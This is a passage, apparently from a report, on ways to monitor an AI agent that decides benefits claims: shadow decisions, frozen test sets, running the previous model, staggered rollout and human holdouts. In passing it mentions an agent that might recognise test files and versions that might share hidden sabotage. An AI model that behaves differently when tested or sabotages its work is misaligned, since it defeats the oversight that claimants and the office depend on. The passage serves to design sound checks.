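The agent can also make the shadow decisions, which costs much less because it can quickly decide every file in the human arm. An office that already has a holdout could add this cheaply, as long as the caseworkers never see its decisions.

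Shadow decisions have limits even when a file contains everything needed to judge them. Grading only the disagreements shows the gap between the agent and the caseworker but misses the 30 errors per 1,000 that both made, so assessors should also grade some files where they agree. The caseworker also has to work from the evidence the agent chose to collect. If the agent asked the applicant for a payslip, a caseworker handling the claim from the start might have asked for something else.

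The bigger limitation is that only one decision takes effect in each case. In the Dane County data from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judges working without the score set cash bail in 89 cases where the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved under a signature bond. Collecting more cases would leave about the same proportion of outcomes unknown.

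### Old files, old models and staggered introduction

A frozen set of old files lets the office compare two versions of the agent on the same files. Suppose an update changes the agent's answer from right to wrong on 2% of all files and from wrong to right on 1%. The error rate rises by 1 percentage point, and the office needs about 2,350 files to detect the change. With separate live files, it would need about 9,500 for each version. Building the set would take two weeks of the monitoring budget, but each rerun would then cost only about $12,000 at $5 per decision.

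A frozen test set becomes less useful with age. It contains no applications made under next year's housing rules, and engineers who keep adjusting the agent to raise its score may overfit it to those files. The agent might also recognise the files as a test. But a frozen set is useful alongside a random audit. If errors rise in the audit while the score on the frozen set stays the same, a change in the live cases is more likely than a general decline in the agent.

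Keeping the previous model running on a random share of live applications removes some of these problems, because both versions face current cases. Unlike a human decider, an old model doesn't get tired, lose its skills or secretly use a chatbot. But it also doesn't learn, so if Parliament changes the income limit and neither version is updated, both will get worse together and the difference between them won't change. The two versions may also share a hidden bias or the same form of sabotage.

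The IRS ended a comparison of this kind before it knew the result. For tax year 2019, it selected about 4,000 returns for its research audits by the old method and 4,000 using AI models. Human examiners did all the audits. According to GAO, the IRS then stopped using the old method, although it didn't expect complete data from 2019 until late 2024 or soon after. It had no written plan for evaluating the AI selection and no performance targets, but it kept the ability to bring the old method back.

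In a staggered introduction, an organisation gives the agent to its offices in random order and compares those that have it with those still waiting. This suits an organisation that can't install the agent everywhere at once. But differences between offices limit the comparison's precision. Suppose 25 offices have the agent and 25 do not, and offices' error rates typically differ from the average by 2 points for reasons unrelated to the agent. The comparison can then reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 points or more, however many files each office handles. Comparing each office with its own past would help. Once every office has the agent, the organisation can no longer use the comparison to detect drift.

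### When only a holdout will do

For ordinary eligibility decisions, the benefits office would probably do better with a random audit, a frozen set and some shadow decisions than with a holdout, because the facts about a claim don't depend on who decides it. Amsterdam's experts could re-investigate old applications for the same reason.

Other checks can't replace the holdout when the outcome depends on the decision. Suppose the agent also decides which claimants receive a home visit, and the office wants to know how many lose their homes within six months. No assessor can tell from a file whether a visit would have prevented an eviction. A shadow decision doesn't help either, because nobody acts on it. The office has to randomly assign claimants to the agent or a human, carry out the decisions each makes, and compare the outcomes.

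The second decider could be the previous model, which costs less than a team of caseworkers, but this is not enough when the case mix keeps changing. Suppose a new housing law comes into force and evictions rise from 6% to 9% among claimants in both models' arms. Evictions may have become harder to prevent, or both models may be sending visitors to the wrong people, and comparing the models would not show which. The frozen files would not help because they all predate the law, and methods that rely on differences between human judges need more human decisions than the office still has.

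Caseworkers who have learned the new law can provide the missing comparison. If evictions in their arm also reach 9%, the models are probably not the cause. If evictions there stay at 6%, the office should change how it chooses whom to visit. Detecting that 3-point difference would take about 490 claimants in the human arm, or nine days of applications at 385 a week, and then a six-month wait. The office could run a holdout only for home visits and use the cheaper checks for eligibility.
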